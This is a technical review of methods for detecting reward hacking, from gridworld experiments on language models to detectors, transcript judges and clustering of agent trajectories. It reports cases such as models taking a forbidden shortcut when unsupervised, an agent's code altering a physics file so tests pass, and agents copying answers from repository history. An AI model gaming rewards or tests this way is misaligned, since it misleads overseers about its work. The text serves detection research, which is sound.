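Leike and colleagues divide the nine environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* into five specification problems and four robustness problems. In the specification problems, the reward that the agent observes differs from its hidden performance score. In the robustness problems, the two are the same, and the difficulty is coping with danger or changed conditions.

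In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the same gridworlds to four language models as grids of text characters. The prompts listed the available actions but did not explain the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the Absent Supervisor environment, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden score but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

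However, subtracting one score from the other can be misleading, because the two count different things and the sign of the difference means little. In one boat race episode, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow from step 36 until the end, yet its average hidden score in that environment (12.7) was higher than its average observed reward (9.4). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps properly and scored 48.4 hidden and 24.1 observed. It is more sensible to compare each score with what a good agent would earn on it.

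Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone. All four started with poor scores and no gap between observed reward and hidden score, which is good evidence that training produced the gap they later showed. In the boat race, the two larger models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned only slightly more observed reward by going round the track, so it would have been hard to tell the two behaviours apart from observed reward alone.

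In Absent Supervisor, a more competent agent can improve both its observed and hidden scores and still take the forbidden shortcut. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 before its training was cut short. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the scores as narrower in the larger model, but on these rounded figures it is about 15 points in both. An alarm that triggers only when the hidden score falls would miss a case like this.

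A good hidden score can also be an accident. In the off-switch environment, a tile may interrupt the agent and shut it down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent resists. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.3, around the estimated maximum, but its observed reward was −1.6. In the trajectories, the model mistook the letter marking the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A model that identified the tile correctly might well have avoided it, so the score is poor evidence of what a more capable agent would do. The low observed reward was a useful warning because it showed that the model was doing the task poorly. Likewise, an agent that wanders at random in the checkpoint maze will seldom loop for long, but this does not show that its reward is safe to train on.

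In the same experiments, Island Navigation rewards the agent for reaching a goal without entering the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water, which ended the episode and so lost them fewer points for wasted steps than wandering around without finding the goal. The observed and hidden scores are identical in this environment, so the failure shows up only when either one is compared with the attainable score of about 45.

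### Automatic detectors

Inspecting curves and replays is practical for fifty agents in a maze but slow for thousands of episodes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate the work. They collected 15,247 episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated walkers, three gridworlds and three environments designed to provoke reward hacking. They revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, but the figures below come from the first version, from July 2025.

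One study combined six detectors. One compares the ratio of training reward to intended reward with the ratio in normal episodes, and another detects drops in the correlation between the two rewards. A third flags unusual sequences of actions. The other three detect odd patterns in the reward signal, scores far outside the normal range, and interference with the code that calculates reward.

The first two detectors, which need the intended reward, contributed most. Removing either one reduced the combined F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the others left it at 0.79 or higher. This supports having an intended reward, though a simple threshold on the ratio scored only 0.51. The ratio would be especially hard to use in the maze because the intended return passes through zero. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour would miss the looping if all fifty agents looped on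 the tile, because none of them would be unusual.

The accuracy figures depend on how Shihab and colleagues labelled the episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of them, with high agreement, and judged that 21.3 percent contained reward hacking. Measured against these labels, the detectors found 81.7 percent of the hacking, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct. In a set of this size, the detectors would find about 375 of 459 cases and raise about 100 false alarms.

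The detectors labelled the other 13,091 episodes, and an episode counted as hacking if at least three of the six flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only from the expert labels. Their figure of 23.7 percent for the whole collection therefore mostly reflects how often at least three detectors flagged an episode. The figure from the expert labels is not a general rate of reward hacking either, because Shihab and colleagues designed some of the environments to produce it.

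Other details also make the headline accuracy weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on new agents. If every algorithm ran in every environment with the stated ten seeds, there would be only about 20 episodes per run. Yet the paper says hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, which is possible only if the recorded episodes were a sample from much longer runs. The paper also describes the 2,156 labelled episodes as "non-hacking" when explaining how a rival detector was trained, which contradicts the 21.3 percent figure. The practice of having people label a sample, and calculating accuracy only on that sample, is still worth copying.

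Shihab and colleagues also varied the design of the reward in a controlled experiment with 600 training runs. Hacking was 31.2 percent lower when the reward matched the true objective closely, and 18.7 percent lower when the agent received reward frequently instead of rarely. The second result does not transfer to the checkpoint maze, where the more frequent reward led to the looping.

### Transcripts and complete logs

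Language models can be unreliable judges of whether an agent cheated, although giving one the trajectory and asking would be much easier. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested such a judge on language-model agents doing computer tasks such as proving theorems and processing data. The judge received the task, the agent's transcript and the official outcome, and was right only 36.4 percent of the time. With a majority vote over three verdicts, it missed 65 percent of the hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs.

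Zheng and colleagues conclude that the transcript does not contain enough information. That is probably part of the explanation, but a judge with no useful information should be right about half the time on a balanced sample. Doing consistently worse suggests that the judge misread real clues, or that its idea of cheating differed from the annotators'. The experiment tested only one way of using a language model as a judge, so the figure may not hold for others.

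Zheng and colleagues' own system, BenchShield, also uses records from the machine that runs the task, such as which files reached the scoring program and where the final reward came from. They report an accuracy of 96 percent, but this excludes 18 of the 144 runs, for which the system gave no verdict. It was right on 121 runs, or 84 percent of the total. The transcript judge could not abstain and was tested on a different sample, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. The difference is still large enough to suggest that a transcript alone is a poor basis for a verdict.

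A record of an agent's actions can leave out what the agent's code does later. In one case, an agent had to write a program to generate movements for a simulated two-legged robot. When the scoring program ran this code, the code changed the physics file so that the robot's body parts weighed almost nothing and almost any movement would pass the test. The agent had already finished acting, and its actions had consisted mostly of writing one permitted file. An auditor could detect the trick by reading the code, but only a record of the scoring run would show that the robot's weight had changed.

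Such exploits can start late in an episode. Zheng and colleagues had people check 456 trajectories, of which 314 contained reward hacking. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run, usually after legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76 percent. GPT-5-mini's loop in the boat race began at step 36 of 50. A total for the whole episode can hide such a change, so it helps to plot how each score accumulates within the episode.

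An experimenter with a small agent can keep a complete log because the environment is a short program that the experimenter controls. The log can include every state and action, the value of each reward term before the terms are summed, and whether each episode ended at the goal or at the time limit. If someone later thinks of a better intended reward, the experimenter can score the same trajectories with it without running the agent again.

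The log has to include the true state as well as what the agent observes. In Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering gridworld, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. A log of its observations would contain the same error the agent is exploiting, while a log of the true state would show that the plants were dry. Logging the true state also makes some simulator bugs easy to find. For example, if the agent's position jumps across a wall between two consecutive steps, the move was impossible under the rules, whatever reward it earned.

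## Grouping what the agent does into behaviours

A complete log lets an experimenter replay any episode, but counting a behaviour also requires a rule for which episodes contain it. A behaviour class is a set of trajectories, or parts of trajectories, that count as the same behaviour under a stated rule. For the checkpoint maze, one possible rule is that an agent loops if it enters the tile at least twice in an episode. A stricter rule could also require that the agent fail to reach the goal. An agent that enters the tile twice and then reaches the goal counts as looping only under the first rule.

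For a class $C$ and a policy $\pi$, the behaviour rate over episodes is

$$m_C(\pi) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}(\tau \in C)$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, point out that research on explaining reinforcement learning agents lacked a formal definition of behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes. Their own definition is very broad. *BXRL* defines a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy. The behaviour rate is one such function, and average speed is another. A rate has the practical advantage that anyone can replay the episodes behind it and dispute the count.

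The reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour more narrowly, as a pattern that repeats across trajectories and leads to the same result. By this definition, looping and then finishing is a different behaviour from looping until the time limit.

Writing a rule by hand works if somebody has already noticed the behaviour, but clustering can suggest rules that nobody had thought of. A clustering algorithm groups similar items without labels to learn from. The experimenter still has to decide which trajectories to collect, how to cut and describe them, what counts as similar, and how many groups to form.

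### Collecting trajectories

The collection should include agents trained with different seeds, and copies of each agent from different points in training. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) show why one run is not enough. They trained three agents to move around a plane with three hills, all equally far from the start, and rewarded each agent for climbing any of them. They repeated the training 50 times and saved a trajectory every 200 steps, for a total of 25,000. Two of the runs ended with similar returns, but only one of the three agents behaved the same way in both.

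Their method groups trajectories without using reward. A neural network compresses each trajectory into one short list of numbers for the whole team and another for each agent. A second network is trained to predict the agents' actions from those lists, so the lists have to contain information about how the agents behave. Trajectories with similar lists form a cluster. One cluster held trajectories from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In another, all three agents headed for the top-left hill.

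Omidshafiei and colleagues call the hill experiment a sanity check, since anyone can see the answer by plotting the paths. They also tried the method on agents from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, whose behaviour had changed a lot during training while the reward curve stayed smooth. The clusters closely matched labels that human experts had given to the saved agents. This is stronger evidence than the hill experiment because the labels existed independently of the clusters.

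In the checkpoint maze, an agent that always starts in the same cell and always takes its preferred action will repeat one episode exactly, so a thousand episodes from it contain no more information than one. Fifty agents with twenty saved copies each would give a thousand trajectories that can differ, though trajectories from copies of the same agent will often be similar.

### Cutting trajectories and describing the pieces

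If an agent loops twenty times and then walks to the goal, a description of the whole episode mixes two activities. Cutting the trajectory into segments can separate them, but it can also make identical behaviour look different. A loop in the maze takes two steps, so a five-step segment of steady looping contains either two or three tile entries, depending on where it begins. A clustering algorithm might separate these into two behaviours. Cutting at every tile entry avoids the problem, but requires assuming in advance that the tile matters.

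*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) uses an algorithm to divide an agent's behaviour into groups. In the task, Mountain Car, a weak car in a valley often has to roll back up the left slope before it has enough energy to climb the right one. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the top. Remman and Lekkas trained one agent and ran it from 100 combinations of starting position and speed.

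At every step, Remman and Lekkas recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network, so each episode became a path through a 64-dimensional space, called the latent space. Two moments are close together in this space if the network processes them similarly, even if the car is in different places. They compressed the 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a method designed to keep near points near and far points far. An algorithm called TRACLUS then cut each path wherever it changed abruptly and grouped segments that lay close together and pointed in similar directions.

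Clustering in the full latent space gave 17 groups, and clustering in the compressed space gave 42. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42, because some of the 17 mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. Using the groups, they noticed odd decisions near the boundary between having enough energy to climb directly and having too little. From one starting state, the car began accelerating right, as it would for a direct climb, but did not continue. Forcing it to accelerate left on the first step raised the episode's return from 17 to 22. From another starting state, forcing it to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the return from 37 to 41.

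With this reward, those gains mean that the agent arrived five steps sooner in one case and four in the other. Both are real improvements, though each was tested from only one starting state. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found both faults by watching the agent.

TRACLUS normally treats isolated segments as noise and leaves them ungrouped. Remman and Lekkas assigned these segments to the nearest group so that their map would cover everything the agent did. That is reasonable for a map, but an experimenter looking for a rare exploit should inspect the isolated segments first, because a behaviour that occurred once or twice will probably be among them.

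### Learned codes

Choosing which events to count requires some idea of what matters. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to read a sequence of states and actions and represent each moment by one code from a fixed list. The network learns what each code stands for. A second network predicts the coming states from the codes, so training favours codes that carry information about what happens next.

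Slight differences in the input can give the same behaviour different codes, so the method then groups the codes. It builds a graph in which each code $c_i$ is a node, and the link from one code to another has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

The count is how often one code follows the other, scaled to a frequency. The second part depends on the distance between the codes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The formula is meant to group codes that follow and resemble each other. However, the version printed in the preprint links codes more strongly when they are further apart, which works against this purpose. The software may use a different formula, but anyone copying the method should use a term that shrinks with distance.

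Spectral clustering then cuts the graph where the links are weak. Adding the weights in both directions gives a symmetric matrix $S$ with entries $S_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - S$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. If the graph consisted of $k$ separate pieces, exactly $k$ of these eigenvalues would be zero. When weak links join the pieces, there are still $k$ small eigenvalues, followed by a jump. Rishav and colleagues choose the number of groups from the largest jump, then use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign the codes to groups.

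One of their test environments was a gridworld with lava and two goals. They used 900 sequences of at most 50 steps, from agents that had not finished training. The 16 codes formed 12 groups, so most groups must contain a single code. The list of codes therefore determined most of the grouping here, and the graph merged few codes.

### How different two trajectories are

An experimenter who knows the checkpoint maze can describe a trajectory with three features: the number of tile entries, whether the agent reached the goal, and the episode length. The table shows seven invented trajectories. Each starts when the agent first stands on the tile, which counts as one entry, and ends at the goal or after 100 steps.

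| What the agent does | Tile entries | Goal reached | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Makes one extra loop, then finishes | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Makes five extra loops, then finishes | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Makes twenty extra loops, then finishes | 21 | 1 | 46 |
| Loops until the time limit | 51 | 0 | 100 |
| Wanders and never finds the goal | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| Pushes against a wall beside the tile | 1 | 0 | 100 |

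The simplest distance is the length of the straight line between two points, with the three numbers as coordinates. By this measure the endless looper is 45 away from the wanderer but about 62 away from the agent that loops twenty times. Reaching the goal hardly affects the distance, because two points can differ by at most 1 in that coordinate but by up to 94 in episode length.

Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 gives all three the same range, so reaching the goal now counts as much as the difference between 1 and 51 tile entries. An experimenter might reasonably want a different balance, and the data don't determine which is right.

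Instead of counting events, an experimenter can compare the paths themselves. Paths usually differ in length, and two agents can do the same thing at different speeds. Dynamic time warping handles this by letting either path wait while the other moves on. For sequences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_m$, with $d$ as the distance between two individual states, it fills in a table:

$$T(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{\,T(i-1,j),\; T(i,j-1),\; T(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

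The table starts with $T(0,0)=0$ and all other entries in row 0 and column 0 set to infinity. The last entry, $T(n,m)$, is the smallest total mismatch possible when matching the two paths without going backwards in either.

Suppose we record the agent's position as the number of steps it has moved beyond the tile. The direct walk is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. If another agent stops at position 2 for ten steps before continuing, all ten steps can be matched to position 2 of the direct walk, so the distance between the two is zero. If an agent loops through the neighbouring cell before finishing, each extra loop adds 1 to the distance.

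Dynamic time warping therefore detects loops well but does not detect dawdling. It would be a poor choice for the maze if dawdling were common, because the designer wants the agent to arrive quickly. Adding elapsed time to the recorded state, or using episode length as a separate feature, would make the delay detectable.

### How many groups to form

With hierarchical clustering, the experimenter doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. The method starts with every trajectory in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats this until one group is left. The experimenter then chooses a cut-off distance and undoes every merge that joined groups further apart than that.

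These results come from applying the procedure to the seven maze trajectories with rescaled features. The distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members, and the cut-off is a fraction of the distance at the last merge.

| Cut-off | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Finishes after at most five extra loops; finishes after twenty; loops until the limit; wanders or pushes against the wall |
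| 0.5 | Finishes; loops until the limit; wanders or pushes against the wall |
| 0.8 | Finishes; does not finish |

At every cut-off in the table, the agent that loops twenty times is in a different group from the one that loops forever. At 0.5, the agent that loops twenty times is even in the same group as the agent that walks straight to the goal. These features therefore don't produce a single "looping" class.

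Clustering only on a different feature, the share of steps on which an agent re-enters the tile, would put the two heavy loopers together. The share is 43 percent for the agent that loops twenty times, 50 percent for the one that loops endlessly and zero for the one that walks straight to the goal. But the clustering would also put the agent that pushes against a wall with the one that walks straight to the goal, since neither ever re-enters the tile.

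He, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from the Test* how much the cut-off can matter with real agents. They train a "challenger" on recorded episodes of the agent they are testing, then search for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward. Each such state reveals an "optimality bug", where the original agent could have earned more reward. In the terms used earlier, this is usually incomplete learning rather than reward hacking.

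To see what the agent was doing in those cases, He and colleagues grouped its trajectories from the bug-triggering starting states using dynamic time warping and hierarchical clustering, and counted the groups at three cut-offs. The table shows these counts and the average number of optimality bugs per run, which should roughly equal the number of trajectories.

| Task | Bugs | Groups at 0.1 | Groups at 0.2 | Groups at 0.3 |
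|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole | 106 | 100 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

He et al. call the groups behavioural patterns. They conclude that MountainCar has three or four, while Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, has hundreds. They attribute MountainCar's low count to its simple states and few actions. The MountainCar result is convincing because thousands of trajectories fall into a few groups at every cut-off.

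The Walker2D result is much weaker. At the finest cut-off there are almost as many groups as trajectories, so nearly every trajectory is its own "pattern". Even at the coarsest cut-off, the average group has only three or four trajectories. A better conclusion would be that this distance finds little repetition among the robot's trajectories. CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is also a simple task, but its number of groups falls from 100 to about 4 as the cut-off rises.

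The cut-off is also relative to the largest merge distance, so a single very unusual trajectory can raise the cut-off and cause other groups to merge. Reporting the group sizes and merge distances would make such effects easier to spot.

Remman and Lekkas found 17 or 42 groups in Mountain Car, while He and colleagues found three or four. The two studies used different agents and different versions of the task, and Remman and Lekkas clustered segments of trajectories instead of whole trajectories. A reported number of groups is hard to interpret without these details.

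### Checking groups and giving them names

One way to test a grouping is to leave out some of the data and repeat the whole procedure, including the rescaling. Two trajectories that were grouped together the first time should usually be grouped together again. The Rand index is the share of pairs that both runs group together or both runs separate. It can be misleadingly high when there are many small groups, because both runs then separate most pairs, so a version that corrects for chance is preferable.

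The maze shows how a grouping can fail this test. Removing the three trajectories that never finish shrinks the ranges of the features, which changes how the other four are grouped even though those four are the same as before. At a cut-off of 0.1, the agent with five extra loops was grouped with the direct walker before the removal and is in a group of its own afterwards. The two groupings match on four of the six pairs among the remaining trajectories.

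When testing whether a group reappears with some of the data left out, it is better to leave out whole agents than individual trajectories. Twenty saved copies of one agent may be nearly identical, so if some of them remain, the group will reappear even when no other agent behaves that way.

A grouping that passes the test is repeatable, but it may not be useful. For example, if the features record which cells an agent visited, episodes from the left half of a maze may form a stable group simply because of where they began.

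The next step is to watch examples from each group. The most typical examples help in choosing a name, and those at the edge show where the name stops fitting. A few random examples guard against judging the group by its clearest cases. If two groups get the same name, either they should be merged or the viewer has missed the difference between them.

The names Rishav and colleagues gave their groups in the lava gridworld show how difficult this can be. Some are specific, such as "crossing lava" and "running into obstacle/wall". But five of the twelve contain the word "exploration", and two groups share the name "transition stage". They attribute the many exploration groups to the agents' incomplete training. They say that one group was hard to verify by eye, though their table lists it as "stuck at obstacle/wall" without a caveat. They also chose $\lambda$ to make the groups readable, so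 readability is not independent evidence that the groups are right.

Rishav and colleagues extend their evaluation to four environments in the journal version. Their method scored higher on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence than methods that explain an agent's decisions by whole trajectories. This supports cutting trajectories into segments, but it is weaker evidence that the names are accurate, because people can prefer a wrong explanation. A more direct test would be to have several people choose a name from the list for each of some unseen segments, then measure how often their choices matched the algorithm's.

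A named group of trajectories becomes a behaviour class once an experimenter writes a rule for what belongs in it. After watching the endless loopers, for example, an experimenter might write "enters the tile at least ten times and does not reach the goal within 100 steps of first reaching the tile". The rule can then classify trajectories from new seeds without running the clustering again. Measuring the behaviour rate on new seeds also avoids the bias of measuring it on the same agents that were used to write the rule.

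### Comparing groups instead of looking for rare events

Sorting everything an agent does takes time, and most of it will be ordinary. But looking only at unusual trajectories would miss common misbehaviour, such as looping that all fifty agents share, and would draw attention to rare but harmless behaviour, such as an agent bumping into a wall once in a thousand episodes.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for finding behaviour that is more common in one group of agents than in others. The tool is for language-model agents that work by running commands on a computer. A language model first briefly describes what the agent did in each action and why, leaving out task-specific details. Another model converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, and a standard technique places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.

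For each group $g$, the tool estimates how densely the group's actions cover each point $p$ on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Here $\hat{f}_g$ is the estimated density for group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. A large positive value marks something that this group does much more than the others. The tool suggests an order for reading the actions, favouring those with a high value and those far from any the reader has already seen.

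Zhong and colleagues tried it on three coding benchmarks. One was Commit0, in which agents have to rewrite code removed from a project. They compared models and found that MiniMax-M2.5 often searched the project's saved history and copied the original code. Nobody had reported this loophole. After the benchmark's maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

The other two cases were already known. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions. In an older setup of SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, the iQuest-Coder model could look up future fixes. These lookups formed a visible cluster even though they were only 2 percent of its actions.

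They measured how many actions a person must read before finding the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The table gives the average over ten random halves of the data.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison (Hodoscope) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Common actions first, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions unlike those already read | 11 | 149 | 40 |
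| Actions outside the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the effort by a factor of about 6 to 23 compared with reading actions at random. The sixfold reduction was on Commit0, where it saved only five actions because misbehaviour was already easy to find.

Choosing actions unlike those already read, which is close to looking for rare events, was slower than reading at random on all three benchmarks. Looking for actions outside the other groups' clusters was also worse than random on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to tune it. They explain that this method cannot distinguish a single unusual action from a repeated behaviour found in only one group. Hodoscope instead looks for areas where one group's actions are concentrated and the other groups' actions are sparse.

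The evidence that comparing groups helps is more limited than the headline figure suggests. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, reading common actions first did almost as well without any comparison. Removing the comparison made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the average of 62 has a standard deviation of 72. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks if misbehaviour is equally common in every group, and that a very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster.

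### Choosing groups for a small agent

The same comparison is simpler in a gridworld, because the experimenter can count events exactly and doesn't need a map or a density estimate. Let $p_g(b)$ be the share of steps on which event $b$ happens in group $g$. Then

$$\Delta_g(b) = p_g(b) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} p_{g'}(b)$$

In the maze, the event is re-entering the tile. After first reaching the tile, an agent that loops until the time limit re-enters it on half its steps, while an agent that takes a direct path never does.

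Suppose fifty agents train with the original checkpoint reward and all of them loop, while another fifty train with half that reward and all finish. The difference for the original group is 0.5, so the looping stands out even though every agent in that group does it. If each of the original fifty agents is treated as its own group instead, all the differences are zero, because comparing seeds can't reveal a behaviour they all share.

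Comparing seeds is useful when only some agents learn a behaviour. If ten of the fifty agents loop, each of the ten has a difference of about 0.41 and each of the others about −0.10. This split is worth investigating because the agents share the same reward, so something else must have caused it.

The choice of reward variants matters in the same way. Checkpoint rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would all favour looping, so comparing agents trained on them would not reveal it. The set should include a variant that differs considerably from the original, such as one without the checkpoint reward. The agent could also be compared with saved copies from early in training, or with a hand-written policy that walks straight to the goal.

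Long episodes can distort the counts. In the example with ten loopers and forty finishers, each looper contributes 100 steps and each finisher only 6. If the experimenter pools all the steps, 40 percent of them are re-entries. If the experimenter instead calculates each agent's share and averages the shares, the result is 10 percent. Both numbers are correct, but the pooled one mostly describes the loopers.

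Some events will differ between groups by chance, especially if the experimenter checks hundreds of them. Zhong and colleagues describe their density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. With a small agent, the experimenter can easily run one by shuffling the group labels among the agents many times and counting how often an equally large difference appears. The experimenter can then use another batch of seeds to confirm the few differences that look interesting.

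### Separate clusters and separate strategies

Finding two clusters does not necessarily mean that the agents learned two strategies. Remman and Lekkas's 42 clusters all came from one policy with its randomness switched off, so that each state always led to the same action. The clusters divide up what that policy does in different situations, and whether to call the parts strategies is a matter of taste.

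In the hill experiment, by contrast, the agents in different runs had learned to go to different hills. The clusters were separate strategies, but the differences were harmless because the hills were equally far away and a designer who only wanted the agents to climb something would have no reason to prefer one. Zhong and colleagues similarly warn that a distinctive cluster may only mean that one model prefers a different way of debugging.

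Clustering can suggest which behaviours to judge, but judging them requires something else, such as an intended reward that the agent never trained on. Averaging the intended reward over a cluster can hide a problem, as averaging over seeds can. For example, at a cut-off of 0.5, the group of finishers in the maze has an average intended return of about 4.1, even though it includes the agent that makes twenty extra loops.

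No choice of distance or cut-off can separate two agents whose trajectories are identical, such as one that loops because looping earns more reward and one that loops because it never found the goal. Features from inside the networks might separate them, but the difference may not be easy to recognise.

Starting both agents in the cell next to the goal may be more revealing. From there, entering the goal is worth 9.9, while going back to the tile to loop is worth only about 6.4. An agent that has learned these values will enter the goal, while one that has never encountered the goal has learned nothing that favours doing so. The test can still mislead if an agent spent so much of its training on the tile that it learned little about the cells near the goal.

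## Testing whether the reward itself favours the behaviour

The values of 9.9 and 6.4 follow from the reward and the rules of the maze, so an experimenter can calculate them before training any agent. The same calculation shows whether an agent that maximises its reward would loop.

The training reward favours an unintended behaviour over the intended one if it gives the unintended behaviour the higher expected return, starting from the same state and using the agent's own discount factor:

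$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{unintended}}) > J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{intended}})$$

A behaviour can meet this condition without being optimal. In the maze, making one extra loop before finishing meets it, although looping forever would earn a higher return. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, not all known examples of reward hacking are optimal for the proxy.

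An experimenter can test the condition without retraining anything, either by scripting both behaviours and comparing their returns or by solving the environment exactly.

### Scripting both behaviours

In the maze, one script steps off the tile and back on forever, and the other walks to the goal. A loop gives −0.1 for the step off and 0.9 for the step back, and it leaves the agent where it began. The value of looping, $L$, therefore satisfies $L = -0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.95^2 L$, which gives

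$$L = \frac{-0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.95^2} = 7.74$$

Finishing takes five steps at −0.1 and a sixth at 9.9:

$$F = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^4) + 0.95^5 \times 9.9 = 7.21$$

Looping forever is worth 0.54 more than finishing without looping, so the reward favours looping. If $L$ and $F$ are the values of these two options, looping $n$ times and then finishing is worth $(1 - 0.95^{2n})L + 0.95^{2n}F$. This is a weighted average of $L$ and $F$, so it can't exceed $L$, the larger of the two.

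In an environment too complicated for such formulas, the experimenter can run the scripts and add up the discounted rewards. The loop never ends, so the experimenter has to stop it at some point, and stopping too soon reverses the result. After 40 steps the looping script's total is only 6.75, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the reward doesn't favour looping. Its total overtakes the finishing script's after 54 steps. If chance affects what happens, the experimenter also needs to run both scripts for many episodes, preferably with the same seeds.

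The script for the intended behaviour has to perform it well. In Lunar Lander, a clumsy landing script might score less than hovering even if a skilled landing would score more. The low score would then be due to the script, so it would not show that the reward favours hovering.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a version of this test in which the experimenter takes a recorded trajectory containing the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original trajectory has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. With discounting, it's best to measure both returns from the point where the trajectories separate, because measuring from an earlier point shrinks the difference. For example, if a looping agent's trajectory is changed only after twenty loops, the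 difference is 0.54 when measured from the change but 0.07 when measured from the first visit to the tile.

Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting to check whether the reward describes the task properly. In the maze, each loop earns 0.8 undiscounted, so twelve loops earn more than the 9.4 for finishing. This comparison indicates a possible problem with the reward whatever discount factor the agent uses, even 0.9, at which finishing is worth more than looping. The undiscounted sum is useful for criticising a reward, but explaining what a particular agent learned requires the discount factor it trained with.

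### Solving the environment exactly

Scripts cover only the behaviours that somebody thought of. Value iteration finds the best policy among all of them, provided the experimenter can list every state and knows the rules. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the update

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\big]$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. No value in the maze exceeds 9.9, so after 135 sweeps every value is correct to within 0.01.

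Stopping much earlier can give the wrong policy. In the maze, the policy that looks best after five sweeps walks to the goal, but the one that looks best after six loops. The goal's reward takes six sweeps to affect the tile's value, and turning back to collect the tile's reward again doesn't look worthwhile until then. A common rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a threshold $\theta$, which leaves an error of at most $\gamma\theta/(1-\gamma)$. With a threshold of 0.01, this bound is 0.19 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

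The exact solution also says what the best agent would do in cells that it seldom visits:

| Steps beyond the tile | Value of going to the goal | Value of going back to loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the tile) | 7.21 | 7.74 |
| 1 | 7.69 | 8.26 |
| 2 | 8.20 | 7.74 |
| 3 | 8.74 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 9.31 | 6.79 |
| 5 | 9.90 | 6.35 |

An agent that has learned the reward well should turn back if it starts one step beyond the tile and walk on to the goal if it starts two steps beyond. This prediction is much more specific than "it loops". If an agent turns back from four steps beyond, the reward doesn't explain that behaviour.

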